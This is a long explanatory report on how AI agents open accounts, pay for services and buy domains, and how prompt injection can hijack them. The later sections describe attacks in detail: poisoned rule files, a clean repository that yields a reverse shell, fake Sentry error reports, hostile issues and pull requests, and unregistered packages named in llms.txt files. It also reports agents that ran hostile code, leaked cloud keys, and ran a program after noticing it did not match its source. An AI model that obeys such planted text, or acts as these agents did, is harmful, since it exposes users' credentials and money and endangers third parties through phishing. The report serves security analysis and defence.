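Services can also let an agent register anonymously, without a user. The agent immediately receives a registration record, which it can exchange for a token with narrow permissions. In WorkOS's example, this token lets the agent read but not write. The agent also receives a claim token, a long random string that can later link the registration to a person. To link them, the agent submits the claim token with the user's email address, and the user confirms a code as before. The agent can then both read and write.

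WorkOS advises services to limit unclaimed agents to exploration. It considers the anonymous start suitable when an organisation owns the data, such as a team's shared resources. For services that hold individual users' documents, it recommends requiring the email address and code before the agent gets any access.

A stolen token can gain permissions when the claim succeeds. In the May version, the agent kept the same API key and the service widened the key's permissions, so anyone who had already copied the key would have gained them too. The June guide closes this gap by telling services to cancel the earlier tokens and issue a new one when the claim succeeds. However, its list of security considerations still warns that a token captured before the claim keeps working with the new permissions, and suggests replacing it only as an option for cautious customers. That warning looks like a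 leftover from the May design, but a developer who follows only the list could build the weaker version.

### Cloudflare's temporary accounts

The design that Cloudflare released on 19 June removes the sign-up. An agent that wants to publish a page usually tries the normal deployment command first. If Wrangler, Cloudflare's command-line tool, finds no credentials on the machine, it prints a message saying that the agent can proceed without logging in by adding an option to the command. The agent then retries with that option. Chatterjee and colleagues explain that Cloudflare changed the tool's output so that agents would learn about the option even if their users didn't know about it.

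After a short automatic computation meant to deter mass requests, Cloudflare creates an account and gives Wrangler a token for it. Wrangler publishes the page at an address under Cloudflare's own domain and prints a claim link, a web address that transfers ownership of the account to whoever opens it and signs in. According to Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)*, the output also includes a notice that continuing means accepting the company's terms of service and privacy policy. The agent can therefore accept the terms by continuing, even if no person has seen the notice.

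The account lasts 60 minutes. During that time Wrangler remembers it, so the agent can test the page, fix it and publish again without creating another. The account can hold more than a single page:

- up to 1,000 files of at most 5 MiB each
- one database of up to 100 MB
- connections to two outside databases
- ten message queues, which pass tasks between programs

This is enough to run a booking site and store its members' data. If nobody claims the account in time, Cloudflare deletes it and everything published from it.

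To keep the site, the secretary opens the claim link, signs in to Cloudflare or creates an account, and follows the prompts. She then owns the site, the database and the other resources the agent created. Further work on the site through Wrangler requires a normal login.

Cloudflare recommends temporary accounts for prototypes and unattended sessions, and permanent ones for production. Wrangler does not create a temporary account when it can already use a Cloudflare credential. The same agent may therefore publish under a developer's real account on the developer's laptop and under a temporary account with no known owner on a fresh machine.

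Chatterjee and colleagues give a commercial reason for removing the sign-up. An agent stuck at a login page "may choose to deploy elsewhere". If agents choose hosts this way, each host has an incentive to ask for less information at sign-up than its competitors.

### How widely companies use these designs

The Stripe protocol has the most visible support, judging by the size of its catalogue, but its rules are less settled. In April, Cloudflare promised that it and Stripe would soon publish a more official specification. In November, Stripe's Provisioning API was still in private preview, and Stripe warned the invited platforms that the details could change.

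There is little evidence that services have adopted auth.md. Cloudflare worked with WorkOS on the launch. PostHog publishes the discovery files, but its *Agent discovery (auth.md)* lists only the ID-JAG as proof for registration, and PostHog offers that in beta to Enterprise customers. For new users, PostHog's auth.md file recommends a command-line wizard that creates an account without a form. In September, WorkOS's hosted product supported anonymous registration and email-based identity with a code, but its documentation did not list the ID-JAG among the identity types. An agent built for one of these services would need a different procedure for the other.

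InfoQ reported in May that the three largest cloud companies, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, all required people to create accounts and manage credentials by hand. None of them was on Stripe's list of providers in late November, although they may have had schemes of their own. Manual setup matters less for developers who already have a cloud account, since their agents can use the inherited cloud profile.

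### The three designs compared

| | Stripe and Cloudflare | auth.md | Temporary accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the user | The orchestrator, such as Stripe | The agent company, or the user by confirming a code; nobody in an anonymous start | Nobody |
| Where a person acts | Signing in to Stripe, adding a payment method, accepting terms; also consenting if an account exists | Consenting to the assertion, or signing in and confirming a code | Only when claiming the account |
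| What the agent receives | A provider's token or key | An access token or API key | A token for the temporary account |
| Where the credential is | Encrypted copies on the machine and at Stripe, and a plain-text environment file | Wherever the agent stores it | With Wrangler on the machine |
| How long it lasts | As the provider decides; the link to the provider stays until someone removes it | An hour for access tokens in WorkOS's examples; as the service decides for API keys | 60 minutes unless somebody claims the account |
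| Main weak point | A hijacked session for which Stripe already vouches | A code that the user confirms without checking what it is for | A claim link that reaches the wrong person |

When Stripe vouches for the tennis club's secretary, it confirms only that she has signed in. If her agent has since read a malicious web page and now follows an outsider's instructions, Cloudflare would still receive a genuine attestation and create whatever the agent asked for. An ID-JAG has the same limit. Requiring a recent sign-in makes an abandoned session less useful to an attacker, but it does not help if the agent has been hijacked while the user is still working. Fresh approval for each new resource would help, provided the user gives it somewhere the agent cannot reach. Stripe asks platforms for this, but its own command-line tool lets an agent skip the confirmation prompts.

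The code in auth.md requires a person to act at the time, but this helps only if that person understands the request. The email check ensures that the right user signs in, but not that she is approving the right agent. Someone who controls an agent could start a registration with the secretary's address and then persuade her to confirm it, either by typing in the code she is shown or, in the older version, by reading it out. When there is an ID-JAG, the confirmation page can name the agent company, because the service takes the name from its own list. When an agent starts with only an email address, there is no such company, so the page has no verified name to show. A busy user who expects her own agent to need a code will probably confirm whichever one appears.

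Exploiting a claim link takes even less, because anyone who has the link can use it. Cloudflare tells users to treat these links as sensitive because they grant ownership. But the agent receives the link as ordinary output, so it can end up in the session log, a shared chat or a bug report. Whoever opens it first and signs in gets the site and its database, which might already contain members' names. The one-hour limit leaves less time for this to happen. The claim token in auth.md's anonymous start carries a similar risk, because whoever holds it can supply the email address the registration will belong to.

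Claiming an account can also harm a legitimate user. If an outsider had steered the agent during that hour, the secretary would take over the booking page and anything else the agent had published, and Cloudflare's records would list her as the owner of all of it.

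## How an agent pays for services and buys domains

The tennis club's booking page can start on a free plan, but a larger database or a custom domain costs money. Payment companies keep the secretary's card number out of the prompt by giving the seller or the agent a substitute for the card, with limits on what it can be used to buy.

### From the secretary's card to the provider's bill

In Stripe Projects, the stand-in is the "shared payment token" that Stripe sends to the provider. If the agent picks a paid Cloudflare plan, the money moves as follows.

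1. The secretary enters her card once, on a Stripe payment page, and Stripe stores it with her account.
2. The agent asks Stripe's command-line tool for the paid plan.
3. Stripe creates a token for Cloudflare and includes it in the request for the service.
4. Cloudflare sets up the plan and charges the token.
5. Stripe collects the money from the card. The secretary is Cloudflare's customer, not Stripe's, for that plan.

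Stripe creates a separate token for each provider, according to Render, which is in the catalogue itself. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* sets out the limits on these tokens. Each one works for a single seller, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry date, and the issuer can revoke it at any time. The seller sees the brand and last four digits of the card, and may also receive Stripe's estimates of the chance that the card is stolen or that a bot is using it. (A high bot score is hard to interpret in a service built for agents.)

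Stripe rejects any charge on an exhausted or revoked token. Orb, which makes billing software, says it then treats the payment as failed and does not try another card, because doing so would get around the user's limit.

Only Cloudflare can charge a token made for Cloudflare, so a stolen token is nearly useless. But a hijacked agent doesn't need to steal one, because Stripe will create a valid token for any paid service the agent requests in the secretary's signed-in session. The monthly spending limit therefore matters more here than keeping the token secret.

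Cloudflare says the default spending limit is $100 a month for each provider, but Kernel, a company that rents out remote browsers, says in its guide to Stripe Projects that it is often $50. Users can change the limit for all providers or just one. Stripe documents a way to do this without any prompts, which an agent could also use, and mentions no separate approval for an increase. Unless Stripe does require approval, a hijacked agent could raise the limit itself, so the limit is more useful against careless spending.

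Stripe's limit also applies only to purchases made with the payment token. Kernel says customers who already have billing set up with it can keep paying that way. An agent that inherits a Cloudflare token may likewise be able to charge purchases to a card the user gave Cloudflare years ago, and the limit would not apply.

Providers can refund a token payment as they would an ordinary card payment. If an agent buys something its user never wanted, Stripe's terms for developers direct the user to the provider. The terms also hold the user responsible, with a narrow exception for Stripe's own technical errors.

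### A card number that works once

Many sellers take payment only through an ordinary card form. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describes how Link, Stripe's consumer wallet, can issue a single-use virtual card to an agent acting for a customer in the United States or Canada. The agent creates a request with the amount, the seller and at least 100 characters on what it is buying and why. The customer has 30 minutes to approve the request on Link's website or in its mobile app. Link then gives the agent the card number.

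If the final price turns out higher, for example because of shipping, the agent must ask for approval again. A customer's wallet can also have spending limits per transaction, per day and per 30 days, although Stripe allows each to be unlimited.

An agent paying with a virtual card sees that card's number, but not the customer's real card number. Stripe advises companies that host agents to write the card details to a file instead of printing them, because printed details can end up in the prompt and in session logs. Anyone who finds the number there could make one purchase up to the approved amount if the agent has not already used it.

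This approval is stronger than the prompts in Stripe Projects because it takes place outside the agent's own tools, although an agent that controls a browser where the user is signed in to Link might still reach the approval page. The weakness is that the agent writes the description the user reads and, for a virtual card, also supplies the seller's name. Link can also issue shared payment tokens and a token for Stripe's own checkout pages, and for those it looks up the seller itself.

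### Paying for a single request

Two protocols let a program pay as part of a web request, so it can make a small purchase without an account or an API key. Both use 402, a web status code that means "Payment Required" and that websites had hardly ever used. Suppose the club's agent needs a forecast for the outdoor courts from a service that charges one cent. The agent requests the forecast, and the server returns a 402 response with the price instead of the forecast. The agent repeats the request with a payment credential attached. The server verifies the payment and returns the forecast.

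The Machine Payments Protocol is the more flexible of the two. Its website lists Stripe and Tempo, a blockchain for payments, as co-authors. The protocol works with cards and with stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies whose value follows an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Stripe's *Machine payments* gives a minimum payment of 50 cents by card and one cent by stablecoin, so an agent would need a stablecoin to pay for the forecast.

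According to MPP's comparison with x402, an agent can pay amounts below a cent by funding a session in advance and signing a voucher for each request. The server collects the total later. A card payment uses a shared payment token, which Link issues after the user approves, but a stablecoin payment needs only a wallet that the agent can sign with.

The other protocol, x402, began at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and moved to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in April 2026. It handles only blockchain payments. The agent signs an authorisation that fixes the amount, recipient, network and expiry. Stripe's *x402* explains that a company called a facilitator then verifies the payment and settles it on the blockchain in about a second.

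A thief can't change a signed authorisation so that it pays someone else, because any change invalidates the signature. The agent's power to sign new authorisations is far more valuable to a thief. Coinbase's software lets developers cap each payment and the total over a period, and restrict who may receive money. Developers have to switch these controls on, and can do so only in the programming language TypeScript. Coinbase warns that without limits, a bad listing in its catalogue of paid services could empty the wallet. It also offers a wallet in which the user sets limits per payment and per session that the agent cannot change.

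In x402's usual payment schemes, a settled payment can't be reversed. There are no chargebacks (refunds that a card company can force), so the buyer gets the money back only if the seller sends it.

Most of these payments are tiny. *A402* (2026) reports that x402 processed more than 100 million payments worth $24 million in its first seven months, an average of about 24 cents each. It also reports that facilitators transfer the money without checking that the seller has done the work. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) describes how an agent can pay and receive nothing, and how an attacker can draw agents to malicious paid services. A single bad purchase at that average price loses little money, but an agent in a loop can repeat it thousands of times.

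| | Who approves | What limits spending | Can the user get the money back? | What a thief of the credential could spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time virtual card | The customer, for each purchase | The approved amount, and any wallet limits | Yes, if the seller refunds it | One purchase up to the approved amount |
| Shared payment token in Stripe Projects | The user, when adding the card; an agent can skip later prompts | A monthly limit for each provider, $100 by default | Yes, if the provider refunds it | Almost nothing with the token alone; up to the limit at every provider with the user's Stripe session |
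| Machine Payments Protocol | The customer for a card token from Link; possibly nobody for a stablecoin | The price of the request, or the money in the session | Yes, if the seller refunds it | One request with a single-use credential; the wallet balance with the power to sign |
| x402 | Possibly nobody, once the agent can sign | Optional caps, otherwise the wallet balance | Only if the seller sends it back | Nothing extra with one signed payment; the wallet balance with the power to sign |

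A card payment through any of these arrangements leaves records with the card company, the seller and Stripe. If the seller refuses a refund, the card company may be able to order one. A buyer who pays in stablecoin, through x402 or the Machine Payments Protocol, has no card company to turn to and depends on the seller's willingness to refund and on limits set beforehand.

### Buying a domain

Four providers in Stripe's catalogue sell domains: Cloudflare, Spaceship, Squarespace and WordPress.com. OSIR, a smaller registrar, also sells them to agents directly. Cloudflare's registrar launched an API in April 2026, and Cloudflare's guide to it documents a full purchase.

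According to Cloudflare, an account that uses that interface needs a token with permission to register domains, a payment method and default contact details for the registrant (the person or organisation that holds the domain). Someone must also have accepted the registration agreement. If the club's account meets these conditions, the purchase takes six steps.

1. **Search.** The agent sends a phrase such as "tennis club", and Cloudflare suggests names with prices. These come from stored data, so a suggested name may already have gone.
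2. **Price.** The agent submits up to 20 names, and Cloudflare asks the registry, the organisation that runs an ending such as .com, whether each is free and what it costs.
3. **Registrant.** Cloudflare uses the account's default contact unless the agent supplies another name, postal address, email address and telephone number. It hides these details from the public record where the ending allows.
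4. **Payment.** Cloudflare charges the account's default payment method. It gives no refund once the registration has gone through.
5. **DNS records.** These entries in the internet's address system tell browsers which server to contact for the name. The agent can add them through the host's API, or the host can add them when the agent connects the domain to the site.
6. **Certificate.** A certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust, confirms that the applicant controls the domain and issues a file that lets browsers open an encrypted connection to it. Many hosts, including Cloudflare, obtain this automatically and free of charge.

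The certificate proves less than many visitors assume. It stops the browser from warning that the site is insecure, and it shows that the connection goes to whoever controls the domain name. The ordinary, automatically issued kind doesn't identify who that is. A scammer can get one within minutes of buying a domain, just as the tennis club can.

Buying a domain takes "three API calls" and a few seconds, according to Cloudflare's *Register domains wherever you build* (2026). Cloudflare tells agents to show the user the name and price before they register anything, but it leaves that step to whoever designs the agent. A registration request needs to contain only the domain name, so Cloudflare can't tell from such a request whether anyone approved the purchase.

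OSIR makes a firmer promise in *Your AI Agent Can Now Buy the Domain Too* (2026), that an assistant cannot buy a domain without asking the user because "nothing happens until you say yes". This is marketing copy, and in its example the user says yes in the chat, so OSIR would learn of the approval from the assistant. OSIR also requires a payment permission, valid for one amount, from the assistant's platform or wallet. The promise may well hold if the wallet asks the user directly, as Link does, but it fails if the wallet lets the assistant approve its own requests.

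### How many domains fit under the cap

An ordinary domain costs about $10 a year. Cloudflare adds no markup to the registry's price. Its sample responses show $8.57 for a .com name, $10.11 for .dev and $11.00 for .app, though these figures are illustrative and may not match current prices. In OSIR's example from October 2026, a .com name costs $10.39 plus a 20-cent fee and card processing costs.

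One provider's default limit of $100 a month covers ten domains at $10 each, or nine at OSIR's $10.59. Because each domain lasts a year, an agent that spent the full $100 on $10 domains every month would control 120 of them by the end of the year.

Stripe's main guide explains that the "global" monthly cap described in the command reference in Stripe's *projects billing* is the default limit for each provider, not a budget shared among them. With a global limit of $100 and three providers, the combined bill can reach $300. Stripe listed 66 providers in late November 2026, which gives the totals below.

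| Case | In one month | In twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| One domain seller, $10 a domain | 10 domains for $100 | 120 domains for $1,200 |
| All four domain sellers at the same price | 40 domains for $400 | 480 domains for $4,800 |
| Every provider in the catalogue at its default limit | $6,600 | $79,200 |

Hardly anyone would reach the maximum in the last row. Some providers may have nothing suitable to sell, others may apply Kernel's lower default, and a bank would probably question the charges long before the end of the year. The rows for domains are more realistic, because it is not unusual for a small web agency to buy ten domains in a month.

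Users can lower the total considerably. If the secretary sets the limit at $1 for every provider and then raises it to $30 for the three that the club uses, the total falls from $6,600 to $153 a month, and the agent can no longer afford a domain from any of the other sellers. Stripe similarly suggests setting a limit for each provider so that the limits add up to the budget. The $30 limit at Cloudflare would still cover two domains at OSIR's price, and nearly a third.

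### A small bill and a large harm

Cloudflare presents the limit as protection for users who worry that an agent might "go a bit overboard" and buy dozens of domains. It works well for that purpose, because a confused agent that keeps buying names costs its user $100, which is annoying but bearable.

This limit protects much less against a hijacked agent, because the harm falls on other people and isn't proportional to the amount spent. With a $10 domain, free hosting and a free certificate, the agent can publish a convincing copy of a bank's login page. If ten visitors type in their passwords, they could lose thousands of dollars while the secretary is charged a tenth of the limit. A $20 limit would still allow that purchase, and a limit below $10 would stop the club from buying its own domain.

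These limits still hinder web fraud, which usually depends on volume. Browsers and email services block malicious domains once they detect them, so an attacker needs a steady supply of new ones, and one hijacked agent limited to ten a month provides few. Spending limits also matter more for resources whose cost rises with use, such as servers for breaking passwords or sending bulk messages, and a hundred dollars buys little of either.

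That reply is right about a single user, but it is weaker if the same malicious text reaches many agents, because each victim has a separate limit. A hundred hijacked agents could together buy a thousand domains a month without any account going over $100, and each provider would see a hundred customers with ordinary bills.

Cloudflare lets customers set budget alerts, which could notify the secretary of unexpected spending and help her end such purchases sooner. But if she sets the threshold high enough to avoid constant messages, buying one domain probably won't trigger an alert. An alert sent after a purchase arrives when the domain already works and the money is spent, though it can still lead her to shut the site down.

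Of these measures, only approval for each purchase can stop the first domain. The approval should happen outside the agent's own tools, as Link's does, and the request should show the exact name as the registrar has it. A secretary who already has a domain for the club would probably refuse a request for another. But she might not notice that one letter of the name had changed if she was expecting the purchase and the price was what she expected.

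## How an outsider takes control of an agent

An outsider can get a website at the tennis club's expense by leaving text where the secretary's agent will read it and act on it. The agent can already open accounts and buy domains, so the outsider doesn't need the secretary's password or card number.

### Why a model obeys text from strangers

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. When a shop's website looks up a customer in its database, it can send the command and the customer's name separately, so the database will not execute the name even if the customer typed a command there. Programmers adopted this method after years of attacks by people who typed database commands into web forms.

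A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. As Jha and colleagues note, even compiler messages share its input with the user's request, and the model has only guidance to give the user's words higher priority.

To do their job, coding agents also have to follow some of the instructions they find, such as the installation steps in a project's introductory file, a fix suggested in an error message, or the steps for reproducing a fault in a bug report. The agent has to judge whether each instruction serves its user, and a hostile one can look like any other setup step.

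### Where strangers can leave text

| Channel | Who can write to it | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Repository files, including setup instructions | The project's owner, and anyone whose changes the owner accepts | When the user asks it to install, change or review the project |
| Standing instruction files, which tell agents how to work on a project | The same people, and the authors of rule files that developers copy from public collections | At the start of a session, with effect until the end |
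| Error reports from a live website | Often anyone who visits the site | When the user asks it to investigate errors |
| Issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests | On a public project, usually anyone with an account | When the user asks about them, or automatically when they arrive |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever maintains the tool | Usually at the start of a session, before it needs the tool |
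| Packages | The maintainer, a thief of the maintainer's token, or the first person to register an unused name | When it installs or inspects the package |
| Website files for agents, such as llms.txt | The site's owner, staff and contractors, or an intruder | When it looks up how to use a service |

Maintainers normally have to approve any change to an established project, but an outsider can submit an error report without anyone's consent. An outsider can also start a new repository and put anything in it, though they then have to persuade someone to open it.

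### Instructions inside the project

The largest experiment concerned standing instruction files. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took five rule files from a popular public collection and paired each with an open-source project. They then inserted 314 hostile instructions into the files, one at a time. These covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The user always made the same harmless request, to reorganise the code according to the rules.

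The tests took place in May 2025 on two code editors with built-in agents, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The models were Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and whatever Cursor's automatic setting selected. On that setting, Cursor carried out between 66.9 and 84.1 per cent of the hostile instructions, depending on the project. It carried out 68.2 per cent of the instructions to obtain credentials and 55.6 per cent of those to send data out. The lowest overall rate was 41.1 per cent, for Copilot with Gemini on one project.

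These rates are out of date because the models are more than a year old. Liu and colleagues also switched off all approval prompts and ran each test only once. They counted an attack as successful even if the agent completed only part of it, although a manual check found that 89.6 per cent of the successes ran in full.

Two smaller tests from the same study are more useful today. In the first, the researchers varied the wording for a set of 20 attacks. Between 15 and 19 attacks succeeded across different wordings of the user's request, but the number ranged from 0 to 19 depending on how the hostile instruction was framed. An attacker therefore gains much more from trying different wordings than a developer gains from phrasing requests carefully.

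In the second, the researchers tried to get the agent to write the hostile commands into the project's own code instead of running them directly, and it did so in 277 of 314 cases. The commands would then run when the developer next started the program, so blocking the agent's shell access would not have stopped them.

An attacker could have the agent edit its own instruction file in the same way. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that attackers can leave back doors in an agent's configuration, memory and tools. One successful injection can then affect later sessions in which the agent doesn't read the original hostile text.

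### A repository that looks clean

A careful reader could have found the instructions that Liu and colleagues planted. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) demonstrated that a repository can be dangerous even if it contains no hostile command. Hall and Engelbrecht published it on 25 June for 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security team.

eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes what happened when Claude Code set up the project. The agent installed the required packages, met a routine error and ran the suggested fix. This started a script that fetched a command from a public internet record and executed it. The researchers then had a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider can type commands on the developer's machine, with all of the developer's permissions.

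Scanners and human reviewers had little to find because the command arrived only while the script was running. The model never saw the command either, so even a model that spotted all hostile text could still have missed this attack, unless it also refused to run scripts that fetch commands from elsewhere. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but eWeek doesn't report the model version or how often the attack worked.

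### False error reports

Sentry collects error reports from websites and apps. A site that uses it typically includes a public key, called a DSN, in the code it sends to visitors, so that their browsers can report errors. Anyone with the key can submit reports but not read them. Sentry documents the key as safe to publish, which was reasonable when only people read the reports.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 2026) describes how an outsider can use this key to submit a false error report containing a supposed fix. When a developer asks an agent to deal with recent errors, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's Model Context Protocol server. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, the planted text is indistinguishable from Sentry's own advice. In Tenet's tests, agents followed it and ran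 a package the researchers controlled.

Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that the method worked with Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, on Windows, macOS and automated cloud systems. Callahan's *Agentjacking* (2026) gives a success rate of 85 per cent, but press accounts differ on whether that covers all three agents or only Claude Code. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the agents ran the code even when told to ignore it.

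Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with exposed keys that would let a stranger submit a false report, though some may have no agent that reads the reports. Its stronger evidence is that more than 100 agents acted on injected errors, at organisations ranging from Fortune 500 companies to independent developers. Tenet sells security for AI agents and so benefits from alarm about them, but agents outside its own laboratory did run its code. CPO Magazine reported that it was unclear whether criminals had used the technique.

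Sentry responded with a content filter, according to Hackread. CPO Magazine reports that Sentry also told the researchers the problem "technically" could not be fixed at the root. That seems right for Sentry's part, because real errors can contain almost any text. A filter can block phrases from known attacks, but it cannot determine whether an unfamiliar suggestion is malicious.

### Issues and pull requests

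Anyone who can file an issue on a public project can send text to the agents that work on it. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary*, which covers work from August 2025, describes how researchers posted a false issue containing instructions on their own demonstration project. A demonstration agent from Anthropic followed the instructions and gave the researchers control of the machine. Cursor, given the same issue, warned the user of the danger and refused to follow the instructions.

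The researchers then put the hostile code in a package and submitted a pull request that added the package to the project's requirements. Cursor had rejected the same threat when it was obvious in the text. But when asked to review open pull requests, it installed the requirements as a routine step to test the change, and the hostile code ran.

Some projects start an agent automatically. Cline, which makes its own coding agent, ran Claude Code whenever anyone opened an issue, let it use a shell, and included the issue's title in the prompt (Willison, 2026). Adnan Khan, a security researcher, showed that a stranger could steer the agent with the title alone and from there reach Cline's production releases.

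The agent in such a setup usually also has a credential. GMO Flatt Security explains that Claude Code uses a token from its own GitHub app when it runs in GitHub's automated workflows, unless the developer supplies another. The default permissions are powerful, which makes setup easier but is dangerous when the workflow reads text from outsiders.

A public issue can also direct an agent to private code in other repositories that the issue's author has no right to see. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) describes such an attack through GitHub's Model Context Protocol server. The attack works when the user's token covers several repositories, because the server does not ask for confirmation before the agent reads each file.

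### Tool descriptions and packages

A tool's author can put instructions in front of an agent earlier than most outsiders can. The harness lists the available tools in the prompt, so the agent may read the author's description before it opens any files. An instruction there also looks natural, because descriptions are supposed to tell the agent when and how to use the tool. If the tool runs on someone else's server, the description may change after the user has approved the tool. Stripe's providers could insert instructions in a similar way, through the notes they write for language models.

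A package's documentation can contain text that misleads the model, or its code can run during installation without the model reading it, as in NVIDIA's test. The first kind of attack has already appeared outside the laboratory. In May 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool for Java, added an instruction intended to make coding agents delete users' work. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports that Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, while other agents did not.

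### Website files written for agents

An llms.txt file is a plain-text guide to a website for AI systems. It might tell an agent which package to install to use the company's service, which makes it useful for provisioning. The sign-up guide that WorkOS designed, auth.md, works similarly.

These files can be dangerous even if nobody has tampered with them. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes a scan by researchers at an Israeli startup of 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. The researchers found 8,265 llms.txt and llms-full.txt files. Of these, 120 (about 1.5 per cent), each on a different site, pointed to packages or domains that nobody had registered.

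The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that did nothing except contact their server. The first contact from a Fortune 500 company came within an hour, and a few dozen more followed from other large companies and startups. The programs recorded as starting the installations included Claude, Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes. The researchers could not choose which models took part, so the test does not measure any model's success rate.

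Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, distinguishes this from prompt injection. The original instruction can be harmless and come from the company itself, and the danger begins when somebody else claims the name. A filter that looks for suspicious wording would therefore find none, and checking that the package exists would not help once an attacker has registered it.

Deliberate tampering is possible too. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) found llms.txt files at 110 hosting-industry domains, none of which had a control that would detect a change. An agent setting up a site is likely to consult these companies' instructions. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt*, which covered a much broader collection, found that 2.54 per cent of the files advertised parked domains (registered names with no real site) to agents. A small share contained instructions addressed to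 the model reading them.

However, Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites* found that 97 per cent of these files received no requests in May 2026. Coding agents made 10 per cent of the requests that the others received, according to Search Engine Journal. An attacker would therefore gain little from altering a random site's file. The startup's results suggest that a much better target is the guides of companies whose software is installed by developers.

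### Whether better models can cure the problem

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, argues that developers cannot repair this flaw in the model. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf tested agents on checking outside code for security problems, a use that AI companies promote. They placed misleading text and a hostile program in a copy of geopy, an open-source library that looks up map coordinates, and asked agents to test the copy's security.

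Claude Code ran the program with all three models the researchers tried (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8), and Codex ran it with GPT-5.5. Both agents were in modes where an AI classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) approves routine commands and refers doubtful ones to the user. The researchers had designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other models without changes.

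In some runs, Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 saw that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both ran the program anyway. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the code contained prompt injections, neither found any.

The institute reports that it repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but it gives no success rate, and both companies have since released newer models. The experiment is good evidence that the models of mid-2026 were vulnerable to a realistic attack, but weaker evidence of how often the attack would succeed against an agent today.

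The AI Now Institute concludes from this that the inability to separate untrusted data from safe instructions is "an inherent limitation" of the models' architecture that filters and further training cannot remove. Tenet also calls it a limitation of the models themselves. AI Now advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data if it can also execute arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. Followed literally, this advice would rule out most uses of a coding agent, including the secretary's.

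The institute also contrasts ordinary files with configuration files, which the agent's own software interprets. Attackers have used configuration files too, and Anthropic issued three patches for such attacks within six months. Programmers can change how software handles a setting much more easily than they can change how a model interprets a plausible sentence in an introductory file, and agents need to read those files to do their work.

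Developers try to make these attacks succeed less often. They train models to disregard planted instructions, screen text and commands with filters, and report in system cards (the safety documents that accompany new models) how many test attacks still succeed. Several results suggest that this work helps. Claude Code stopped the jqwik instruction, and Cursor refused NVIDIA's false issue. In one project used by Liu and colleagues, Claude 4 Sonnet followed 69.1 per cent of the hostile instructions in Cursor but 52.2 per cent in Copilot, so the software around a model can make a large difference.

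But NVIDIA's researchers got past Cursor's refusal with a single change of method. eWeek cites a January 2026 review of 78 studies, which found that attackers who adjust their text can bypass many published defences. Jha and colleagues conclude that most defences for coding agents rely on the model's judgement, which is what these attacks exploit.

AI Now claims that attacks will always remain possible, and developers claim that they can make them rarer. These claims can both be true. The failure of four models doesn't prove that every future model will fail, but no result here shows a model that reliably separates instructions from data. Until a model does, it is safer to assume that some attacks will succeed, and how often they succeed matters a great deal.

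### Why a low rate can still be dangerous

Suppose that a hostile text hijacks an agent in 1 per cent of attempts. If *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, then 1 − *p* is the chance that it fails. The chance that all of *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a defence stops 99 per cent of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

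The formula assumes that each attempt is independent of the others, which is often untrue. An average success rate of 1 per cent could mean that every hostile text works once in a hundred readings, or that one text in a hundred always works and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a failed text achieves nothing. In tests by Liu and colleagues, success ranged from none of 20 to 19 of 20 depending on the framing, which suggests that the choice of text matters a lot. The formula may therefore overstate the danger from an attacker who keeps reusing one text.

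The success rate from a fixed set of test attacks can understate the risk of a hijack. The AI Now Institute points out that an attacker can study a model's replies, see which parts of an attack it flags as unsafe, and remove them before trying again. Later attempts are then more likely to succeed than the first.

An attacker can also target many people. The secretary may rarely encounter a hostile text, so a 1 per cent success rate could be a small risk for her. But if a hostile text in a popular package or guide reaches a thousand agents, and an average of 1 per cent follow it, the attacker can expect to hijack about ten, whether or not the attempts are independent.

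## What a hijacked agent can build for an attacker

In most documented attacks on coding agents, the agent finds credentials and sends them to the attacker. A hijacked agent that can open accounts, buy domains and publish software could also build things for the attacker, such as a fake login page. Leaked credentials mainly endanger the user and the user's employer, but a fake login page endangers anyone who visits it.

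### A leak in under two minutes

Mitiga's *The Take-Home Test* (2026) describes one leak. A developer received a private invitation to a coding exercise, supposedly part of a job application. The repository contained a normal-looking web application and no malware, but someone had hidden instructions in files that coding agents read. The developer opened the repository in Cursor, with the agent set to run commands without approval, and asked how to start the project.

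The agent read the hidden instructions at 14:02:11 and opened the file with the developer's cloud keys 29 seconds later. It then looked up which cloud account the keys belonged to, listed the infrastructure there and searched the project for more secrets. At 14:04:02, 1 minute 51 seconds after reading the instructions, it sent the results to the attacker through an outside tool that the repository had supplied. Security software on the machine raised no alert because developers run the same commands every day.

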